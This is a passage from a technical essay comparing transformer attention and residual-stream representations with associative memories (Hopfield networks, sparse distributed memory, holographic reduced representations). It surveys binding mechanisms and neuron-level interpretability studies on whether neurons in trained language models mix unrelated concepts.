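Sparse distributed memory, a different associative memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988, leads to nearly the same formula. It has many neurons, each with a fixed random binary address. To store a pattern, the memory adds it to the contents of every neuron whose address differs from the pattern's in at most a certain number of bits. To read, it averages the contents of all neurons within the same distance of the query. A pattern close to the query counts for more because more of the neurons being read contain it.

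Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, showed that the number of neurons a query shares with a stored pattern falls roughly exponentially as the query moves away from the pattern. Attention weights also depend exponentially on the match between query and key, so attention behaves like sparse distributed memory if the vectors have length 1 and $\beta$ has a suitable value.

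They tested this on a transformer variant that rescales queries and keys to length 1 and learns $\beta$ during training. After training on five translation tasks, its heads had learned values between 10 and 25. Kanerva's memory has one optimal $\beta$ for tolerating noisy queries and another for storing as many patterns as possible, and the learned values fall between the two. Results from GPT-2, where they had to infer $\beta$ indirectly, largely agreed. The test is loose because the range between the two optimal values is wide, and those values assume random patterns and a neuron at each of the $2^{64}$ possible addresses.

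Each neuron in Kanerva's model is polysemantic because it holds a sum of every pattern stored nearby. Bricken and Pehlevan compare this model with attention by averaging over the neurons and keeping only the weight each pattern receives. An attention head has no such neurons and compares the query with each key directly. The two formulas can therefore match even though attention lacks the mechanism that made Kanerva's neurons polysemantic.

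### One step or many

A Hopfield network updates its state repeatedly until it settles, while an attention layer runs once. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is enough to retrieve a pattern that is well separated from the others. Their theorem doesn't cover heads that average over many tokens, which they found to be the majority.

Updating repeatedly until the state settles, as a Hopfield network does, can make the answer worse. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, trained a single attention layer to recover a clean point from a noisy one, given a set of other clean points. In one task, all the clean points lay in a random 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional space. The best estimate projects the noisy point onto that subspace and shrinks it by a third. The result is usually not one of the stored points, so settling on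 the nearest stored point would give a less accurate estimate.

Attention without the softmax learned nearly the ideal weights from a random start. The product of its two learned scales was 0.327, close to the theoretical value of 1/3. Ordinary softmax attention did about as well. Smart and colleagues showed that the trained layer takes one step down a Hopfield-style energy, and that this works better than continuing to a minimum. In the table above, a single update at $\beta = 5$ still gives the most weight to the pattern that best matches the query, but repeating the update until it converges removes that difference. These results are good support for the energy interpretation, but they make attention look less like a memory, because the useful output is not one of the stored patterns.

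Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so, as Dehghani points out, the stack of layers doesn't apply one update repeatedly until a single energy settles, as a Hopfield network does. Some models come closer. *A Framework for Non-Linear Attention via Modern Hopfield Networks* (2025) describes one, the Energy Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly to lower an energy designed for the purpose.

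Even an energy-based model may not settle into a stable state. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) tracked the energy of one such model as it processed sentences with relative clauses. The energy levelled off at the fifth pass, then changed more sharply at the sixth. At the fifth pass, it was higher for clauses like "the reporter that the senator attacked" than for "the reporter that attacked the senator", and people also find the first type harder. *When Context Misleads* (2026) computes a Hopfield-style energy in Dutch GPT-2 models to measure how coherent a story is. This use doesn't require the layers to lower the energy.

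### Separate queries, keys and values

The exact equivalence uses the same vectors as keys and values. A transformer learns separate projections for them, and this breaks the link to the energy. Suppose a head scores the match between the current token $r$ and another token $y_j$ as $r^\top A y_j$, where $A$ combines the query and key projections. The natural energy is

$$E(r) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_j e^{\beta\, r^\top A y_j},$$

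and its downhill direction is $A\sum_j p_j y_j$, where $p_j$ is the attention paid to token $j$. To go downhill, the head would have to write with the same matrix $A$ that it uses for scoring. An ordinary head writes $B\sum_j p_j y_j$ instead, with a separately learned $B$. Nothing prevents $B$ from being $-A$, in which case every step would go uphill.

*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) ties the two matrices in this way, so that each layer is one gradient step on an energy function. A transformer can therefore have an energy function, but this construction depends on tied weights, which ordinary transformers lack.

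The comparison is also harder to make for self-attention, where every token is both a query and a key. Ramsauer and colleagues' derivation updates one query while the patterns stay fixed, but in self-attention all the tokens change together, as *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) also notes. If all the tokens shared one Hopfield-style energy, any influence between two tokens would have to run both ways, as it does between units in the classical network, whose weights are symmetric. But in a model that predicts the next token, earlier tokens don't attend to later ones, so later tokens can't influence them.

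The weights of pretrained models reflect this. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measured how symmetric $A$ is in many such models and found it more symmetric in models like BERT than in next-token predictors such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral. They attribute this to the outer products of token vectors that each training step adds to $A$. Training a model to fill in missing words uses each pair of tokens in both roles, which makes the total roughly symmetric, while next-token prediction uses each pair in only one direction. Ramsauer and colleagues' evidence about attention heads therefore comes from the kind of model that suits the Hopfield comparison better, whereas most of today's chatbots are next-token predictors.

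Attention can also be described as an associative memory without an energy function. A Hopfield network is auto-associative: a damaged pattern retrieves the intact version of itself. A hetero-associative memory retrieves a different pattern, as when "France" retrieves "Paris". Burns (2024), in *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model*, follows Beren Millidge and colleagues in describing attention as hetero-associative in form, and adds that a head could learn any mixture of auto-association and hetero-association because training sets the key and value projections. I think this correctly describes an ordinary head, but it makes the comparison with Hopfield networks much less specific, since any soft lookup table would also fit the description.

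*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) extends the comparison by treating self-attention as a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network. The general version suggests a new kind of layer that passes its attention scores to the next layer.

### A memory of the current text

A classical Hopfield network stores its patterns in its weights, whereas the patterns in an attention head are the keys of the tokens in the current text and are lost when that text is gone. Attention can look up where a story's heroine lives only if the text includes that fact. Burns considers it misleading to call such tokens memories in the traditional sense.

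Bricken and Pehlevan reply that the MLP layers supply the lasting memories. They cite an experiment in which other researchers replaced the MLP layers with extra attention keys and values that were learned in training and stayed the same for every input. The modified model performed as well as the original, which shows that attention with fixed patterns can replace MLP layers. It doesn't show that ordinary MLPs work in the same way. Softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the stored patterns, whereas each MLP neuron computes its activation independently of the others.

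### Whether this explains shared neurons

The classical Hopfield network clearly uses weight superposition, because every weight contains a contribution from every pattern. The version that matches attention keeps each pattern in its own column of $X$, so it does not use weight superposition. An attention head likewise keeps a separate key and value for each token, and interference occurs only when the softmax gives some weight to the wrong tokens. The change that brought Hopfield networks closer to attention therefore removed the shared storage that made them seem relevant to superposition.

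Krotov and Hopfield showed that a dense memory making a single update is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer, in which each memory is a hidden neuron and the power $n$ determines the activation function. They trained such networks, with 2,000 memories each, to recognize handwritten digits. At $n = 2$, which corresponds to ReLU, the memories did not look like digits, and the network recognized an image by combining several of them. At high powers, the memories came to resemble whole digits, and a single one could determine the answer. The activation function can therefore influence whether a network uses shared neurons or dedicated ones. But a neuron that detects a part common to several digits is shared by related things, as Cammarata would expect.

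In an earlier design by Krotov and Hopfield, the number of memories could grow at most in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a design in which it grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. This requires memories to share neurons, since giving each memory its own neuron would allow only linear growth. Associative memories can therefore be built with either separate or shared neurons for their memories.

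Burns proposes a more direct link, using a model in which a graph connects related memories and two numbers set the strength of auto-association and hetero-association. If both numbers are positive, recalling a memory always brings back some of its neighbours. Burns used the model to reproduce the order of frames in a video and to answer questions about a family tree. In the family tree, setting the network to "Marge" and stimulating the units for "husband" leads it to "Homer". He hypothesizes that superposition will result if transformers efficiently learn structures like these.

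The hypothesis remains close to untested. Burns's experiments use his own memory model, and he suggests applying the idea to transformers in later work. No one seems to have published a direct test in a trained transformer in 2025 or 2026. The experiments also don't create the conditions for feature superposition, because recalling several patterns together is different from having more features than dimensions. One experiment stores 30 patterns in 1,000 neurons, which leaves ample room for each pattern to have its own perpendicular direction.

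Burns also discusses polysemantic neurons and superposition together, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Mixing the two kinds of association isn't necessary for superposition, because the toy model of Elhage and colleagues develops it while only reconstructing its input. Mixing might still increase superposition, which one could test by training small transformers on tasks that combine copying and mapping in different proportions, keeping the number of features and dimensions fixed, and measuring how much the feature directions overlap.

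## Language model vectors compared with holographic memory

Kohonen's matrix and the Hopfield network spread their contents over roughly $d^2$ weights, while holographic memory stores its associations in a single vector of $d$ numbers, no longer than the items themselves. Of the three, holographic memory therefore looks most like the residual stream, which is also a single vector that represents many features at once.

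The name comes from the optical hologram, which Dennis Gabor invented in the late 1940s. In the modern version, one half of a split laser beam, the reference beam, goes straight to a photographic plate. The other half lights up an object, which scatters it onto the same plate. If the complex numbers $R$ and $O$ stand for the two light waves at some point, the plate records the brightness

$$|R+O|^2 = |R|^2 + |O|^2 + O\bar{R} + \bar{O}R,$$

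where the bar reverses a wave's phase. Shining the reference beam through the developed plate multiplies all of this by $R$. The third term becomes $O|R|^2$, the object's own wave times a constant, so a viewer sees the object as if it were still there. A second exposure, with the reference beam at another angle, can add another scene to the same plate.

Memory researchers borrowed two properties of holograms. Light from every part of the scene reaches every part of the holographic plate, so a fragment of the plate still shows the whole scene, though less sharply and from fewer angles. A scratch on the plate slightly blurs the whole image instead of deleting one object.

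### From sums to pairs

A sum of vectors shows which things are present but not how they are related. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) give the example of a duck and a capybara, whose vectors have the same sum whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. Telling these apart requires binding, an operation that combines a role, such as "on top", with a filler, such as "duck". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks were inherently limited in expressing such relations, and researchers have been proposing binding operations in response ever since.

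In 1990, Smolensky proposed binding roles to fillers with the tensor product. The result has the same form as Kohonen's memory, a sum of outer products $f r^\top$, with each role $r$ as a key and its filler $f$ as the value. Multiplying this sum by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the wanted role and 0 with all the others gives that role's filler without interference. The drawback is that each pair takes $d^2$ numbers, and binding a whole structure to another role takes $d^3$.

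Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, squeeze the product back into $d$ numbers. They bind with circular convolution:

$$(a \circledast b)_j = \sum_k a_k\, b_{j-k},$$

where the positions run from 0 to $d-1$ and wrap around. With three numbers per vector, the first entry is $a_0b_0 + a_1b_2 + a_2b_1$. Each entry adds up one wrapped diagonal of the outer product.

Unbinding uses an approximate inverse of $a$, formed by keeping its first entry in place and reversing the order of the rest. Convolving this inverse with $a \circledast b$ gives $b$ plus noise, because convolving $a$ with its approximate inverse compares $a$ with shifted copies of itself. The match is about 1 with no shift and about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any other shift. These mismatches add up to noise about as long as $b$, even when the memory holds only one pair. Plate's system therefore needs a clean-up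 memory, a separate list of every known vector, from which it picks the one most similar to the noisy result. The holographic vector only needs to contain enough information to pick the right vector from that list.

Plate's scheme belongs to a family called vector symbolic architectures, which combine vectors by adding or binding them. The sum of two vectors resembles both, while binding them produces a vector that resembles neither. In the Fourier version of Plate's scheme, which is closest to the optical hologram, each entry is a complex number of length 1, and binding multiplies corresponding entries. The simplest version also binds by multiplying corresponding entries, but each entry is +1 or −1.

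### Ten pairs in one vector

Suppose a memory has to store ten role-filler pairs, such as "on top" with "duck" and "place" with "pond". Each role $r_k$ and each filler $f_k$ is a random vector of $d$ entries, all +1 or −1. With $\odot$ for elementwise multiplication, the memory is

$$m = \sum_{k=1}^{10} r_k \odot f_k.$$

To find the first filler, multiply by the first role. Every entry of $r_1 \odot r_1$ is 1, so the role cancels itself out:

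$$r_1 \odot m = f_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{10} r_1 \odot r_k \odot f_k.$$

The other nine terms are still random vectors, unlike any filler. Clean-up then scores each of 50,000 candidates by taking its dot product with this result and dividing by $d$. The right filler scores 1 plus noise. A wrong one scores a sum of ten random overlaps, with a typical size of $\sqrt{10/d}$. The largest of 50,000 such scores is about 4.65 times that size, according to the $\sqrt{2\log n}$ formula used for matrix memories, which again gives a slight overestimate.

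| $d$ | Typical wrong score | Largest wrong score | Right score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1 ± 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1 ± 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 1 ± 0.3 |

Recall works easily with 10,000 dimensions and usually fails with 100. The middle row also shows the hologram's first property, because any 1,000 entries of the 10,000-entry memory form a smaller memory that still contains all ten pairs, with more noise. The memory has the second property too. Reversing the sign of a random fifth of the entries lowers the right score from 1 to about 0.6 and leaves the wrong scores about as small as before, so all ten fillers remain readable.

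Without the roles, the memory would be a sum of ten fillers. All ten would score about 1, and nothing would show which one was on top.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, worked out how often this kind of recall succeeds. They analyzed sequences, in which binding marks each item's place in the order, but the calculation for role-filler pairs is the same. If a vector of $N$ numbers holds $M$ items and there are $D$ candidates, the probability of a correct answer is

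$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-h^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big[\Phi(h+s)\big]^{D-1}\,dh, \qquad s = \sqrt{N/M}.$$

Scores are measured in standard deviations of the noise. The right candidate scores $s$ plus a random amount $h$. Recall succeeds if all $D-1$ wrong candidates score lower, which each does with probability $\Phi(h+s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 100-dimensional example, $s$ is about 3.2 and recall succeeds roughly one time in seven. For 10,000 dimensions, $s$ is about 32 and errors practically never happen.

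For a small error rate $\epsilon$, they derived a handy approximation:

$$\frac{N}{M} \approx 4\,\big[\ln(D-1) - \ln(2\epsilon)\big].$$

With 50,000 candidates and a 1% error rate, each pair needs about 59 dimensions. Ten pairs would need about 590, and a vector as long as Qwen3-8B's residual stream could hold about 70 pairs if it contained nothing else. With ten times as many candidates, each pair would need only about 68 dimensions.

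The same formula covers Plate's convolution, its Fourier version and the version with +1 and −1, and it matched Frady and colleagues' simulations of all three. Such a vector can hold at most about half a bit of information per number, although at that load many individual answers are wrong. Frady and colleagues also trained the item vectors and the readout with gradient descent, and found no improvement over random ones. However, their items were also random, so there were no relationships for training to exploit, whereas text contains many.

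### What addition leaves out

Feature superposition corresponds to the adding operation in holographic memory. Elhage and colleagues' toy model only has to recover which features are present, not which ones belong together.

A model could avoid binding by having a separate direction for every combination, such as "duck on top" and "duck underneath". Geometry doesn't rule this out, because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. But Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that having one concept for every word in every grammatical position would require far too many concepts. If the directions were unrelated, whatever a model learned about a word as a subject would also be useless when the word was an object.

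Attention could supply some binding. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a scheme that represents the ordered pair $(x, y)$ as $Ax + By$, where $A$ and $B$ are different fixed matrices. This resembles holographic memory, where binding a vector to a fixed role also amounts to multiplying it by a matrix. For the +1 and −1 vectors, the matrix has the role's entries along its diagonal, and for circular convolution, its columns are shifted copies of the role. An attention head also multiplies whatever it copies by a matrix, so a head that copies from the previous token could mark the copied information as belonging to that token.

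The comparison is loose. Wattenberg and Viégas note that transformers also have nonlinearities, that each head's matrix has low rank, and that nothing guarantees the matrices are different enough to keep the copies distinct. If models bind this way, a concept has several directions, one for each matrix that has copied it. Interpretability researchers might then count one concept as several features. They might also find that the best direction for detecting toxic text differs from the best one for suppressing it.

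### Translating model vectors into a holographic code

The most direct attempt to connect language models to vector symbolic architectures is the Hyperdimensional Probe. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, trained a network to translate a model's internal vectors into the +1 and −1 code described above. They used analogies such as "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso", without the last word. The target for this one was

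$$\text{sign}\big(\text{denmark} \odot \text{krone} + \text{mexico} \odot \text{peso}\big),$$

where each name stands for one of 2,996 random vectors with 4,096 entries. For input, they took the vectors at the last token from the second half of the model's layers, grouped them into five clusters and added up the cluster averages. A three-layer network with 55 to 71 million parameters then learned the translation. If the translation is good, multiplying the output by the vector for Mexico should give something close to the vector for peso.

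Bronzini and colleagues did this for six models, from GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to Llama 4 Scout (109 billion), and tested the probes on a different wording ("Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to"). On average, the missing word ranked first 83% of the time, ranging from 69% for GPT-2 to 89% for Llama 3.1 8B. The score fell to 8% when they scrambled the input vectors and to 10% when they tried to unbind with unrelated concepts. The models themselves predicted the right next word only 35% of the time.

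They compared the probe with two other methods. Converting the model's internal vectors directly into next-token predictions found the missing word in 54% of cases. Sparse autoencoders found it among their ten most active features in 46% of cases and among the top hundred in 82%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained using the correct answers and the autoencoders were not.

A more serious problem is that the test sentences reused the word pairs from the training sentences in new wording. A probe with tens of millions of parameters could learn that "Mexico" plus "currency" means "peso", and then fill in "peso" whenever the model's vector contained "Mexico" and "currency". The scrambled inputs don't rule this out, because scrambling removes those two words as well. The procedure also chose which word to unbind with by comparing the results with the words in the prompt and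 the correct answer, which may have raised the score further. A better test would leave some pairs out of training. Another would give every country a random currency in the training targets and check whether the probe did just as well.

Llama 4 Scout gave the right next word in only 8% of cases, mostly because it predicted a space instead, while the probe found the answer in 87%. Bronzini and colleagues conclude that the model represented the answer but failed to output it. This is plausible, since the right word was among the model's top five predictions half the time, but the probe could also have supplied some of the answers itself.

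Even a perfect score would not show that language models bind by multiplication. The researchers chose the random vectors and the multiplication, then trained the probe to produce the resulting code. It could have learned a different code for the same information. The translation also runs in only one direction, so the researchers couldn't edit the code and see how the model's behaviour changed. In a preliminary two-way version, they switched a model's output from one language to another, but they edited only single concepts, such as "German" or "Spanish", not bound pairs.

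### Fitting tensor products

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues showed that tensor products could reconstruct the internal vectors of recurrent networks. Unlike the Hyperdimensional Probe, their method starts from the roles and fillers and is used to predict the network's vector. It also learns the role and filler vectors instead of drawing them at random.

Zhang and McCoy extended the method to language models using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They summed the outer products for subject, verb and object, applied a learned linear map, and compared the result with the model's vector at the full stop. The calculated vectors accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the vectors of three language models, including Qwen3-8B, and more than 90% in three embedding models, which are trained to represent whole texts as vectors.

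Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the fitted tensor products could predict the effects of editing a model. Given "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should continue with "linguist". Activation patching, a standard experiment, replaces one internal vector with the vector from a run in which the first sentence is about an actor, and measures how the answer shifts. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the difference between the two vectors from the tensor products. The two methods had almost identical effects in all three language models, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and token positions.

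This is better evidence than a decoding score, because the predicted vectors change what the model does. But in the patching tests, the method used 128 dimensions for 82 words and four dimensions for three roles, which is enough to give every word an unrelated vector in every role. A good fit therefore shows that the model's vector is roughly a sum of three parts, one for each role, but not that "chef" as a subject has anything in common with "chef" as an object. A smaller experiment is more informative about that, because Zhang and McCoy left some combinations of word and role out of training and the fit still carried over to them. All these results come from fixed sentence patterns with roles that the researchers specified in advance.

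Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, faced the same issue in OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had found that a linear probe can read the state of each square from the model's vectors. This takes 192 separate directions, one for each combination of the 64 squares and three possible states (empty, the current player's or the opponent's). Lee and colleagues replaced these with a vector for each square, a vector for each state, and a learned map that combines them. If the square vectors have 64 dimensions, this only rewrites the 192 directions in another form. That isn't possible with 52 dimensions, but the combined probe still read the board with 99% accuracy, using little more than half as many parameters as the separate probes.

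They then trained the same kind of probe on artificial vectors, made by giving each combination of square and state its own random vector and adding these up. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, even though the combinations shared no square or state vectors. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model uses tensor products.

OthelloGPT's learned square vectors reflect the layout of the board, whereas a vector symbolic architecture would normally give the 64 squares unrelated random vectors. About 60% of the learned vectors' nearest neighbours were adjacent squares on the real board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the artificial vectors. When Lee and colleagues edited the board by swapping one square's state in the tensor product, the model's predicted moves changed almost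 exactly as the rules require. Edits using the ordinary linear probes worked equally well, though, and the researchers explicitly don't claim that OthelloGPT performs tensor products.

### Tags on separate tokens

A transformer doesn't have to fit a whole scene into one vector, because every token has its own vector. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a binding method that uses this. They gave LLaMA 30B short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. According to them, the model adds a tag, called a "binding ID", to the vectors for Alice and France, and a different tag to the vectors for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

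They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many passages, then used it to swap the tags on the countries. The model's accuracy fell from about 99% to between 0% and 3%, because it now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the tags on the people had the same effect. Swapping both restored the original pairing, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors used in place of the estimated difference had almost no effect.

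These experiments are strong evidence that the tags do the binding, but the mechanism is quite different from a holographic one. The model attaches the tags by addition, so summing all four tagged vectors would lose the pairing, because the total would be the same whichever country had which tag. The method works because the vectors stay at separate tokens, where attention can compare them.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tried, but also found a question-answering task in which the model bound its items in another way. With longer lists, the picture gets more complicated. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to 20 items and found three ways of retrieving an answer. They separated these by copying the last token's vector from one prompt to another:

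- The original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim.
- The other prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann.

The model should now answer "jam" if the copied vector means "the second pair", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the answer from the other prompt. All three answers occurred. Position in the list was the dominant mechanism near the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. A combination of all three mechanisms reproduced the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. A single binding operation, of the kind that defines a vector symbolic architecture, would not reproduce them as well.

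When a passage gives several facts about each person, such as their birthplace and current home, a tag also has to distinguish between the facts. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied such passages in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, they found a plane in which the vectors for the answers form a grid. One direction corresponds to the order in which the passage introduces the people, and the other to the order in which it introduces the kinds of fact. Disturbing the vectors within this plane sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in a random plane had little effect. This comparison is a fairly weak test, since most random directions probably have little to do with any one answer. Stronger evidence is that moving the vectors one step along the second direction shifted the model's output towards the answer for the next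 kind of fact.

A designer of a holographic memory would choose random, nearly perpendicular tags, so that no two were especially easy to confuse. The tags in language models are ordered, and neighbouring positions have similar tags. This fits a result from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. When the copied vector pointed to the middle of a long list, many of the model's answers matched none of the three mechanisms, and those answers tended to come from nearby positions. With random tags, we would expect them to be spread over the whole list.

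## Do neurons in trained models mix unrelated concepts?

The theory of associative memory doesn't settle whether neurons in trained language models mix unrelated concepts, so researchers have to examine the neurons. In 2023, researchers on one large project could make sense of fewer than 2% of them, whereas Cammarata estimated in 2026 that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. Models and tools improved between the two studies, which also measured different things.

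### The discouraging results of 2023

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of a text. The score was roughly the correlation between predicted and actual activations. About 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7 when the test included texts that activated them very strongly, but only 0.2% did on random texts alone. Cammarata now gives the 1.7% figure as the interpretable share by the project's most generous measure.

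A neuron can score low without mixing concepts. Suppose a neuron activates equally strongly on two rare, unrelated triggers, and the description perfectly captures one and omits the other. The correlation is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so this neuron would just pass. With three such triggers and a description of only one, it would be 0.58. The neurons that failed must have had at least three triggers, a poor description, or activations that varied in ways no short description could predict.

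*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A model this small has to use its neurons broadly on either account, but these inputs have no obvious category in common.

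Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found more mixed results in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They trained classifiers to detect properties of the text, such as being in French, using only a few neurons. Some properties had a nearly dedicated neuron, mostly in the middle layers. In the early layers, detecting phrases like "social security" required a combination of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. The researchers chose which properties to look for, so their results don't show what percentage of all neurons mix unrelated concepts.

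### Small circuits for single behaviours

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, for example to choose "like" over "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how much that activation affects the preference for the right verb. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations.

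Keeping only about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons left its preference on new sentences almost intact, while setting just those 200 to their averages nearly eliminated the preference. Circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were no smaller than this one. Part of the improvement over earlier work came from using activations instead of MLP outputs. The rest came from a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, which treats the model's nonlinearities as fixed at their current settings and needs only one backward pass.

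The figure of 200 applies only to the difference between singular and plural, because setting the other neurons to their averages, instead of to zero, preserves whatever the test sentences have in common.

For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state. These are real effects of very few neurons, but the 23 were hand-picked, and even their descriptions don't always clearly fit their group. For example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'".

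Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons without choosing the behaviours in advance. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B that most influenced the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then used a clustering algorithm to sort them into groups, or communities. On new prompts, they tested the effect of switching off a community, and of switching off nearly everything else in the same MLP layers.

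One community has six neurons, spread over six layers, that help the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top choice is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues measured the change in next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", switching off the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. The median was 0.053 when they kept the six neurons, plus four others that are active on most text, and switched off the remaining 86,000 or so in those layers.

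The six neurons largely duplicate one another. One neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the behaviour by itself, but removing any one of the six has almost no effect, so testing them one at a time can miss their importance. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The true share could be higher, because the method covers only the last token of each prompt and misses groups that work across several positions.

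A small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one function. If a model represents each person with a different set of three neurons from the same 20, every person has a three-neuron circuit, but each neuron helps represent 171 of the 1,140 possible people. The "an" community comes closer to showing a single function, since 99.7% of the prompts on which the whole community passed the tests ended in "an". But this result describes the group, and a neuron in it could also work with other neurons on something else. The clustering would hide that second function because, at any one setting, it puts each neuron in only one group.

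### Auditing neurons one at a time

Cammarata's 90% estimate is for individual neurons, whose main job often came with small, related offshoots. In the Qwen3-32B audits, about 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Results were similar for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 90% of poles having one main job would mean that both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons, and the two jobs could differ. Cammarata also warns that the percentage depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one thing. In smaller samples examined more closely, about 97% were free of arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. That standard is easier to meet than having one job, because a neuron with several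 related jobs would also meet it.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drove a neuron's activation and which later parts used its output. They then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes", so two activations can belong to the same mode even if the texts look different. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

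They also had software agents investigate neurons and write descriptions of them. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A neuron that mixes unrelated concepts could still score this high. For example, a neuron might respond to Colorado in 90% of its activating passages and to something unrelated in the other 10%. If half the test passages activate the neuron and half are random, a description that mentions only Colorado would get 90% of the activating passages right and nearly all the random ones, for an accuracy of about 95%.

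A neuron can respond to unrelated concepts even when a description of it scores well. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, reports three examples from the small model Gemma 3 270M. Neuron 139 responds to web styling and conversational prose, and one description of it scored 0.64. Neuron 331 responds to chemistry, biology and software, and its description scored 0.79. Neuron 543 responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, but its description scored 0.93.

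Descriptions can also do badly on this kind of test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 neurons, then use each description to judge which of 20 passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The paper's own model, which keeps only the strongest activations, scored 0.866. This was 43% better than an ordinary dense model with the same loss, which implies that the dense model scored about 0.61. The gap between 0.61 and 95% is probably due partly to the model that wrote the descriptions and the passages in the test, as well as to the neurons.

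The other two tests by Tigges and colleagues are harder to pass. In one, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. The predicted values undid 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could undo. In the other, agents used the description to write new text, and some of it activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, but they don't rule out a second trigger that the description leaves out.

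### What a neuron writes

All these audits start from the text that activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap looked at the output vector instead and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

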